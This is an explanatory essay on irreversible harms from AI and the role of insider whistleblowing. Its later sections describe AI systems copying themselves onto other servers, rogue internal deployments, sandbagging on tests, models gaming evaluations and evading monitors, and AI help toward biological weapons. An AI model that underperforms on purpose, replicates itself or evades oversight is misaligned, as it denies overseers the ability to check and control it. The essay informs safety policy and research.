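# Irreversible Harms from AI Development and the Role of Early Insider Warnings

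## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause irreversible harms, meaning harms that are impossible to undo or that would take more time or resources to undo than the people affected could bear. Irreversibility comes in degrees. A company can restore a wiped database from a backup in a day, a country might need years to rebuild a wrecked power grid, and nobody can bring back the dead. The harder a harm is to reverse, the more important it is that somebody notices the danger in time to prevent it.

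One argument about who that somebody might be concerns the frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. It gives a special place to insiders: current or former employees, contractors and evaluators with access to non-public facts about a company's systems or conduct. An insider who discloses danger or wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it is engaged in whistleblowing. The argument has four premises:

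1. Some harms from AI are irreversible.
2. The point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm, may pass before people outside the company can see the danger.
3. Insiders can see the danger sooner.
4. A warning that reaches someone able to act can prevent the harm.

If all four premises are true, societies have a strong reason to want insiders to speak early, and to listen when they do. Where the premises might fail depends a good deal on how companies make and use their models.

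### How companies build, test and use a model

A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, analyse images and do many other tasks. It is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together these model weights make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

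The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a large amount of data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they alternate between refining the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and testing it, until it meets their specification. Finally they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful content or a tool for accessing the web, to make a system people can use.

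Some of the tests measure dangerous abilities. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such results are among the earliest signs of danger, and at first only the developer's staff and any outside evaluators it has given access can see them.

The finished system is increasingly an AI agent, which can act in the world with limited human supervision. It can plan, use software tools and hand parts of a job to other agents. A person can read an email drafted by an AI before sending it, but an agent that sends the email itself, or changes a live database, may do damage before anyone can step in.

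A company can use a model without releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their best systems internally to automate AI research, and they point out that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get.

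A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, so that it can still watch for misuse and change or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight". Nobody can then recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without being monitored.

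### Where each premise can fail

Publishing a model's weights is the plainest example of an irreversible step in AI, but whether harm follows depends on what people do with the model and how well others defend themselves. A stronger claim of irreversibility concerns loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this term for scenarios in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Because irreversibility is part of the definition, the dispute is over whether loss of control can happen. It would require AI systems with the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

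Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing a loss of control. It also estimated that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so findings like this go out of date quickly.

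Permanent harm could also come through lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to change. Stix and colleagues describe a company that automates its own research, pulls far ahead of everyone else and accumulates power unobserved, to the point of disrupting democratic institutions. In that scenario, other people lose control over the company, even if nobody loses control of a machine.

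The premise about timing depends on oversight, the ability of people other than a system's developers to see what a company is building and to stop or change it. Oversight lags by the time it takes for news of a danger to get from the first person who sees it to someone able to stop it. Suppose a danger first appears in an internal test, the point of no return comes eight months later, and a regulator needs three months to halt the project. If the regulator learns of the danger from outside evidence in month six, the project stops in month nine, a month too late, whereas a warning from an insider in month two would stop it in month five.

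The insider's warning makes a difference only under some timelines. If outside evidence appears in month four, the regulator finishes in month seven without the insider's help. Even the insider's warning comes too late if the point of no return is in month four. The argument therefore applies to dangers that develop too quickly for ordinary oversight but slowly enough for a response aided by an insider, and it takes evidence to show that a given danger is one of them.

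The main reason to think that some are comes from Stix and colleagues, who expect the most capable systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them, where outsiders have no sound basis for judging what the systems do or how risky they are. The secrecy that makes this premise plausible also makes it hard to test. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about current internal deployment, and they found no public evidence either way on whether companies use such systems with minimal scrutiny.

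Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has long argued instead that the safest way to develop AI is to release it to the public, so that people find its flaws early and developers correct them, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. On this view, release shortens the oversight lag. This is a serious reply when flaws show up in ordinary use and someone can still repair them, but it has little bearing on a system the company never releases.

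The evidence is mixed on whether insiders see more than outsiders. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that frontier companies hold the fullest information about their models' abilities and risks. They also observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms, and that developers alone cannot fully understand AI. These observations are compatible if they concern different moments. Staff are well placed to notice a dangerous ability in a test before release, while the people a product injures, and those who study them, are well placed to notice an injury afterwards. The argument about insiders therefore depends on there being dangers that can be seen before release.

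Even then, the staff may miss the dangers. Models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. If testing doesn't reveal a danger, insiders won't know about it either, and nobody can give an early warning.

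Experience in other industries offers some support. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes whistleblowing as particularly effective where one side holds information that the other lacks, and gives corporate wrongdoing as the example. The comparison applies only partly to AI. An employee who exposes a fraud can usually produce records of something that has already happened, but one who fears an AI system is often making a forecast, and colleagues who have read the same test results may disagree with it.

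The remaining claim is that a warning can prevent the harm. This requires the recipient to believe the warning, have the power to act, and know of a measure that would work. The history of tobacco regulation gives grounds for doubt. Bommasani and colleagues recount that strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and that the first American regulation of the tobacco industry, in 1966, required a single line of warning on the packet. Cigarette makers had confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly stressing uncertainty. Better disclosure would have helped, but the authorities were slow to act even on the evidence that was already public. Bommasani and colleagues also caution against assuming that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

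Companies and their critics also disagree about who the able recipient is. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling for protected ways to reach boards, regulators and the public. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and to a safety committee that includes members of its board. This response implies that the company can hear a warning and act on it, while the signatories feared that the company might itself be the problem.

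A warning can also be a false alarm, meaning that the danger was not real. A false alarm may lead a company to abandon a useful product or a country to adopt a bad law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence risks leaving people exposed.

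Finally, all four premises have to be true of the same danger, and it is easy to support each one with evidence about a different danger. Releasing a model's weights is certainly irreversible, but it happens in public. An insider can add knowledge, before the release, of what the model can do. Loss of control during internal deployment would be both hidden and permanent, but it is also the danger whose likelihood experts dispute most.

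### The argument in official writing

Academics, as well as campaigners and worried employees, talk about irreversible harm from AI. After vetoing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars, Li Fei-Fei, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern the technology. The resulting report, published in June 2025, is the work of academics writing in their own capacity and endorses no particular bill.

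Bommasani and colleagues write that, without proper safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases "potentially irreversible harms", but that experts disagree on how likely this is. They report that opinions on when the less settled risks, such as loss of control and AI-assisted biological attack, might arise range from within a few months to decades away. They advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to the risks society already faces from earlier technologies such as search engines.

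Bommasani and colleagues base their case for acting under this uncertainty partly on the history of the internet. Its designers built the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program intended to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. Researchers had identified such weaknesses years earlier, but the weaknesses outlasted the incident because they were part of the internet's foundations by the time it became a commercial system. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to govern AI well may close in the same way. They say they do not know whether those who fear the worst are right, but that inaction would be extremely harmful if they are.

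The report's main recommendations include whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and publication of safety information. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed whistleblower protection as a light-touch measure that gives government vital information about risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) presented a later bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

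The California report contains material for all four premises, but Bommasani and colleagues do not combine them into the full argument, so citing the report in support of that argument requires some care. They defend whistleblower protection as a way to expose misconduct and systemic risks and to hold developers to account, and that defence would hold even if every harm from AI were repairable.

### Four ways to warn

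An internal report goes to a manager, a company hotline, a safety committee or the board. The insider can include confidential details. The recipients can stop a training run or a release faster than anyone else, but they may also have the strongest reasons to continue.

An insider who goes to a regulator gives the same kind of detail to an official outside the company. The value of the disclosure depends on that official's legal powers and technical skill. Many of the dangers that worry insiders arise from conduct that breaks no existing law, so the regulator may understand the problem and still have no authority to intervene.

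A public resignation shows that the person holds a view strongly enough to give up a job for it, and it can draw attention within hours. But it may contain little that anyone can check, particularly if a confidentiality agreement still binds the person. Former employees also lose access to the company's systems, so their knowledge starts to go out of date.

Having several signatures gives an open letter more weight and the signers some protection, but a statement that a dozen people can all accept tends to be general. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for example, asks companies to adopt four principles and identifies no dangerous system. Such a letter can give a legislator a reason to hold hearings, but a regulator who must decide whether to halt a particular model next week needs test results, dates and names of systems, which a confidential disclosure is more likely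 to provide.

### The judgements a reader has to make

An employee with a troubling test result, an official who receives it, a legislator drafting a bill and a journalist with a leaked memo have different powers, but they face much the same decisions. They have to judge whether the harm is permanent, which depends on who could repair it, at what price and how soon. They also have to decide how much permanence should count, since a small permanent loss may matter less than a huge one that people can eventually repair. Their deadline for acting is the point of no return minus the time the remedy takes, and it can fall well before any damage is visible. They need to assess what the author of the warning was in a position to know and whether anyone else can check it. Finally, they have to choose a response, which could be anything from asking for the underlying documents, which takes little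 effort and can start the same day, to stopping a project that may turn out to have been safe.

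## How to judge whether a harm can be undone

It is hard to judge whether a harm is permanent, partly because people use "irreversible" in several senses and seldom say which they mean. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 articles that relied on the idea and found that 74.7 per cent did not define it. Some scientists reserve the word for changes that nobody could ever reverse, such as the extinction of a species. Others apply it to changes that will outlast a chosen period, and these periods vary widely. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

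Taken literally, "irreversible" applies to everything, because time runs in one direction and so every loss is final in a trivial sense. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis on an afternoon when he could have worked and can never get that afternoon back. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, point out that one can just as easily argue that nothing is irreversible, since people could in principle undo the effects of any change with enough time, energy and resources.

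A past event cannot be undone, but a condition such as good health or a working power supply may return. If a government builds a highway in May, as Sunstein observes, nobody can use the land for anything else that month, though a later government can still remove the highway. Pols and Romijn hold that whether a change is reversible always depends on the party concerned and its capacities, values and resources. Soil re-forms on a geological timescale, for example, which is too slow to help villagers whose fertile soil has washed away. To judge whether a harm is irreversible, we therefore need to know which condition must be restored and who needs it.

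### Five questions

A usable test can start from there:

1. What state would count as restored?
2. Can anyone reach that state at all?
3. What would it cost, and who would pay?
4. How long would it take?
5. Would anyone still have the power and the will to do it?

In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". He assesses it by whether something else can substitute for what people lost, what it costs to revoke the action, and how long the effects last.

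Whether a substitute will do depends on what people valued. In Pols and Romijn's example, someone who breaks a friend's escargot tongs and buys a new pair has restored everything the friend cared about, but a community that loses a sacred grove may not accept a newly planted one. Similarly, a shop that loses its stock list can use any accurate replacement, but a family that loses the only photographs of a dead relative needs those same photographs back. Whoever caused the damage has an incentive to define restoration in a way that is easy to achieve, so the people affected should have a say in what counts as restored. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough.

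A harm cannot be undone if nobody can restore the earlier state. For example, no technician can recover a file once every copy and trace of it is gone. Even when a repair is physically possible, the harm may be permanent in practice because the repair is far beyond the means of the people who need it.

The cost of undoing a harm therefore has to be compared with the budget of whoever would pay for it. Pols and Romijn describe a threshold at which a community can no longer reverse a change itself, although a national government or an international organisation still could. They also note that one harm can make others harder to reverse. A community that has suffered a lasting financial setback can afford fewer repairs, so damage it could once have fixed becomes permanent for it, even though the damage is no larger.

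Time matters because people have to live with the harm until the repair is complete. It also affects the cost of repair, which Verbruggen treats as changing over time. A bank that notices a fraudulent transfer within the hour may only have to cancel it, but if it notices a month later, it may have to pursue the money through several countries.

Undoing a harm also takes people with the authority, skills and equipment to do it, and the harm may have removed those people. Even people who could undo it need a reason to act. If the only people who can reverse a change profit from it, the change may last indefinitely, even if reversing it would be cheap.

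Most of the answers are matters of degree. Verbruggen describes a range from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with complete irreversibility as its end point. But a harm is irreversible for the people affected if they could not bear the cost of repair, could not survive the wait, or could not get anyone in charge to authorise it, even if the other answers are favourable. A warning is therefore more useful if it gives these answers as well as calling the harm irreversible. An official can do more with "the utility has no spare transformers and would wait two years for new ones" than with "the damage would be irreversible".

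The answers can also correct a label that is too broad. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) uses "consequential irreversibility" for digital actions whose legal, financial or reputational effects spread through institutions and cannot be undone. Its examples include a judge publishing a sentence and a moderator removing a post during a political crisis. Both actions can be partly reversed. A higher court can overturn the sentence, but the defendant cannot get back the time already spent in prison. The moderator can restore the post, but not the audience it would have had during the crisis.

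Whether a harm can be undone is a separate question from how bad it is. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it. Pols and Romijn mention education as a change that may be irreversible and good.

### Two senses of irreversibility

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible damage usually have one of two ideas in mind. One is the loss of something irreplaceable. People do not value a species of tiger in the way they value money, and if it dies out, no payment would amount to getting it back. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures them all. Sunstein adds that an incommensurable good is not infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect an endangered species.

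Irreversibility can also mean losing the option to choose later. Sunstein takes his main example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined officials deciding whether to open a virgin redwood forest to loggers. If the officials preserve the forest this year, they can still allow logging next year, when they may know more about what the forest is worth, but they can't reverse a decision to log it. While they are uncertain and expect to learn more, they have a reason to pay something for the forest's option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open.

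An action can remove an option without destroying anything irreplaceable. A company that spends heavily on an advertising campaign cannot recover the money, so it has lost an option, but nothing unique is gone. Publishing a model's weights also gives up an option without destroying anything. By contrast, an AI agent that wipes the only recordings of a language nobody speaks any more destroys something irreplaceable.

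These two kinds of loss also support different conclusions. Losing an option is a reason to pay a premium for flexibility, and one can at least try to estimate how large the premium should be. On Sunstein's account, losing something irreplaceable is a reason not to treat the loss as just another cost, but it doesn't call for any particular policy.

Caution can also cause either kind of loss. Sunstein points out that a country that burns less coal to protect the climate may rely more on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. If a regulator delays an AI medical system that works, some patients may die waiting, and approving the system later won't help them.

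### A person, a society and humanity

The answers to the five questions also depend on who is harmed. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by whether they affect a person, a group or all of humankind, and by whether the victims could endure them. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or irreversibly cripples them, so that they have far less chance of living the sort of life they hope for. Examples include death, severe brain damage or a lifetime in prison for a person, and genocide or permanent enslavement for a people.

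The same event can be endurable on one scale and terminal on another. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. It is endurable on the global scale because humanity could eventually recover, but it could be terminal for the groups it persecutes. An AI disaster would likewise be irreversible for the people it killed even if their society recovered, and their deaths alone would not show that recovery was impossible.

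Bostrom uses the term "existential risk" for terminal risks on the global scale. In his later and more widely used definition, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divides such risks into four classes, which rely on the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest attainable:

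- In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches it in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Only the first class requires extinction.

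In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts these catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value.

Permanence matters a great deal at this scale. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the second war rules out any human future. The argument depends on the premise that it matters whether future people come to exist. In *Concepts of existential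 catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) notes that some theories of population ethics may not support that premise, and that people who doubt that extinction would be so bad can still regard permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe.

Both definitions are hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe permanence. Greaves points out that if a totalitarian regime used AI to take over the world, someone judging the event soon afterwards could not be certain that the regime would last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider a regime that leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. The takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent.

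"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" proposes to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world. A free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 10 per cent. The takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 10, which is a catastrophe whether or not anyone escapes later. If the chance of escape then disappears, the expected value falls from 10 to zero, which is a second catastrophe.

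This definition makes irreversibility a matter of degree, even for humanity as a whole. A sceptic can therefore fairly ask someone who warns of such an outcome how likely recovery would be and what it would take, but not for proof that a regime would last for ever, which nobody can give. But the definition depends on probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective ones in mind, which are hard to establish for an event that has never happened.

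### Harms and the steps that lead to them

The point of no return can come long before the final disaster. In another example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a regime rules the world for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and the last humans starve. The takeover did most of the damage, because after it, human extinction was only a matter of time.

An irreversible step, such as publishing model weights, is an action that nobody can take back and that makes harm possible without itself injuring anybody. If a criminal uses the published model for fraud, a bank may be able to refund the victims. If a terrorist uses it to help make a weapon, people may die. The step is irreversible in both cases, but the harm is irreversible only in the second. A reversible step can also lead to irreversible harm. A company can disconnect an AI agent at any moment, but the agent may delete the only copy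 of a file before the company does so.

Someone who warns about an irreversible step therefore also has to argue that the step would lead to harm. Greaves discusses an extreme case in which someone helps a stranger across the road and, through a chain of consequences nobody could have foreseen, causes a totalitarian takeover a century later. It would be strange to call the kindness a catastrophe. One remedy she considers is to count only outcomes that follow predictably, or that would still follow if the starting conditions had been slightly different. By that standard, someone who warns against publishing a model has to show that serious harm is a foreseeable result.

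A commitment can become harder to reverse as it proceeds, so there may be no clear date when it becomes irreversible. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on the American law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer reasoned that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly complete project than one that has just started, partly because people instinctively resist tearing down what they have built. An agency that starts without the study has therefore already increased the risk to the environment, and a court may have grounds to stop the work before any damage occurs. A company that has built a data centre for a new model and promised the model to customers may be in a similar position. It could still cancel, but becomes less likely to do so each month.

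### The test applied to six cases

The answers below are rough and assume ordinary circumstances. Publishing model weights is an action rather than a harm in itself, so that row covers only whether anyone could reverse the publication.

| Case | Restored state | Can anyone reach it? | Cost | Time | Power and will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | The earlier version runs again | Yes, if the company kept it | Usually low | Hours or days | The company has both, unless the faulty version is more profitable |
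| Data deleted by an AI agent | The same data, or an accurate replacement | Yes with a backup; perhaps not without one | Low with a backup; high if staff must rebuild the data | Hours to months | The owner normally has both |
| Published weights | Nobody outside the developer has a copy | Not in practice, once people have downloaded them | Beyond anyone's means | No foreseeable end | Nobody can search every computer, and holders have little reason to delete their copies |
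| Released pathogen | The disease stops spreading; the dead live again | Perhaps for the spread; no for the dead | Very high | Months to decades, or never | Governments have the will, but may lack vaccines, staff or cooperation |
| Entrenched regime | People can choose and remove their rulers | Yes in principle | Possibly many lives | Years to centuries | The rulers have the power but not the will; their opponents have the will but not the power |
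| Extinction | Humanity exists again | No | No payment would help | Never | Nobody is left |

In the first two cases, whether the harm can be undone depends largely on what people did beforehand. A company that saves each version of its model and keeps backups where its AI agents cannot reach them can easily reverse a whole class of accidents. An employee or inspector can check for these safeguards long before anything goes wrong, without forecasting what an AI system will do.

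The pathogen should be assessed twice, once for society and once for the people it kills, because their deaths are irreversible even if society brings the outbreak under control. A purely technical assessment would get the regime wrong. No law of nature prevents its removal, and regimes have fallen before. Its permanence depends almost entirely on whether anyone able to remove it would want to, and therefore on how far new technology lets rulers do without the soldiers, officials and workers who might otherwise refuse to obey.

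## How harms from AI could become permanent

Researchers have described at least six routes by which AI could cause permanent harm. Each is a chain of events with a point of no return, and the evidence for some links in each chain is stronger than for others. The time available to respond could range from hours, if a thief copies a model, to decades, if a society gradually becomes dependent on AI. The routes can also combine, for example if a stolen model helps someone develop a weapon.

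### Copies of model weights

A model exists in many copies before its developer releases anything. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that companies normally train a frontier model as many instances on different chips and save it at many stages during training. The files are also easy to move, since the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A few chips can run a model that took many thousands to train, so a thief needs far less equipment than the developer did.

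If a company shares a model's weights with a limited group, the authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though confirming that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, the authorities can no longer contain them.

Deleting a model after an alarming test result may be enough for a company that only wants to stop using it, but deletion alone would not convince a rival government that the model is gone. Even if tamper-proof records of the training existed, Barnett explains, someone might have extracted the weights from the chips, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. The point of no return therefore depends on who needs the assurance. A company trying to keep a model away from criminals reaches it when the first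 copy leaves the company's control, but two countries that distrust each other may reach it as soon as one of them has trained the model.

There is strong evidence that nobody can recall copies of a model, but it is less clear that the copies would do lasting harm. A copied model does not improve unless someone develops it further, and the people defending against it may have a newer one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If the gap stays that short, a theft mostly gives the thief early access to abilities that open models would soon have.

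AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and malicious people being able to use it. Governments and companies can use those months to strengthen their defences, and a leak permanently shortens the time they have.

### AI systems that copy themselves

Stolen weights have no effect until someone runs them, but an AI system that could copy itself would not need a person to steal or run its weights. It would have to obtain its own weights and some computing power, install a copy on another machine, and keep that copy running while people tried to remove it.

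AISI tests simplified versions of these tasks in a set of evaluations called RepliBench. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of them, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It explains that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do all of them might still fail at the whole sequence.

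Later experiments have tried the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, reports that three open-weight models each broke into a vulnerable server and copied itself onto it, and that the copies could do the same to new targets. On 12 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published its own experiments with models small enough to run on cheap household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could perform the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence from start to finish. Stronger models completed it, but in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security steps. Anthropic forecast that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate,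 but expected them to spread slowly.

Security experts disagreed about how seriously to take Anthropic's warning. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

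*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes survival as a race. Persistence becomes practical when new copies appear faster than people take the old ones down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Suppose a population of 1,000 AI copies produces new copies at a rate of 10 per cent a day, while defenders remove 5 per cent a day. The population grows by 5 per cent a day and doubles in about two weeks. If the defenders then find a way to remove 15 per cent a day, it halves in about two weeks. Defenders may therefore still be able to reverse the growth after copies start being made faster than they are removed. The growth becomes irreversible when nobody can remove copies faster, or secure the machines they spread to, by means people could bear.

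An AI system might also persist unnoticed inside the company that built it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

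METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, so the finding may already be out of date. The exercise was also a limited check on the companies, which could redact non-public details and could withdraw silently before approving the use of their information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

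If an AI system did spread around the world, governments would have few good ways to remove it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three last resorts. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to produce strong effects over a tenth of the Earth's land. Ordinary buildings would protect some of the equipment inside. The damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI system, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

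Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. The directory that translates website names into numerical addresses may be the easiest part to disable, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep much of the directory working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. The third option, releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the system down or compete with it for computing power, is speculative, and people might lose control of the tools as well.

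Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that prevention is most important. He considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, so he left out local ones such as cutting power to a data centre. His study gives good reason to doubt that a quick global remedy exists, but does not show that recovery would be impossible.

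There is little evidence on whether the copies could survive a determined effort to remove them, or whether an AI system would try to spread at all. In late 2025 AISI had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Agents have since taken other unauthorised actions. AISI contained those described in its *Incident Report* of August 2026 within about an hour of discovering them. Barnett adds that a system could spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

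### Help with biological weapons

An AI system can contribute to permanent harm even while it remains under human control, by giving dangerous knowledge to a person who wants to use it. For example, someone who intends to kill many people could use a model's advice to make and release a biological agent, and the disease could spread before the authorities can contain it.

The evidence is strongest for the advice. AISI had non-experts write a plan for a laboratory procedure involving viruses, some using frontier models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that the models made success almost five times more likely, which overstates the result unless success was rare. If 20 people in 100 succeed with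 the internet alone, multiplying the odds by 4.7 means about 54 in 100 succeed with a model, or 2.7 times as many.

To turn a written plan into a weapon, an attacker would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time to work undetected. AISI found that models could help in the laboratory too, where the 2025 systems gave advice on failed experiments that was up to 90 per cent better than that of human experts. The same models could not complete some biological design tasks from start to finish. The most uncertain part of this route is how much AI help raises the chance of a successful attack, because nobody can safely test the whole process from plan to attack.

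If an AI system advises a user on how to cause an outbreak, the harm to society becomes irreversible once the disease spreads faster than health services can contain it. The company loses its chance to withhold the advice much earlier, because closing a suspicious account does not erase what the user has already learned.

Safeguards can delay this, though probably not forever. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but the expert effort needed to bypass safeguards against some kinds of malicious request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. AISI also observes that the cost of developing a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, which makes it harder to ensure that every developer of such a model adds safeguards. The delay is valuable if governments use it to prepare for outbreaks.

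### AI research that people cannot check

AI companies are racing to automate their own research, according to Barnett. This could leave people unable to check everything that AI systems produce. Suppose a company's staff can carefully review 100 changes to its software and training methods each week, and its AI systems propose 100. If the number of weekly proposals doubles every four months and the staff stays the same size, reviewers will be able to check only one change in eight after a year. The company then has to slow down, accept most changes unread or ask other AI systems to review them.

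A flaw that developers miss in one model could affect later models. A model with an aim its developers did not intend may help train its successor, write the successor's tests and report on the results. A company that discovers the problem several generations later may not know which of its models or tests it can still trust.

AISI has studied "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. Using models that researchers had induced to sandbag, it compared monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning with probes that examine its internal activity. For small models, the probes worked well on all tasks, while the monitors became less accurate on harder ones. Both were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, although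 it could not rule out sandbagging that the monitor had missed.

These results suggest that checking may become less reliable as the work gets harder. They do not show that a harmful flaw has passed, or would pass, from one generation of models to the next, and that step is the weakest part of the argument. People already rely on a lot of software they have not read, and a company willing to fall behind its competitors can do research only as fast as its reviewers can check it.

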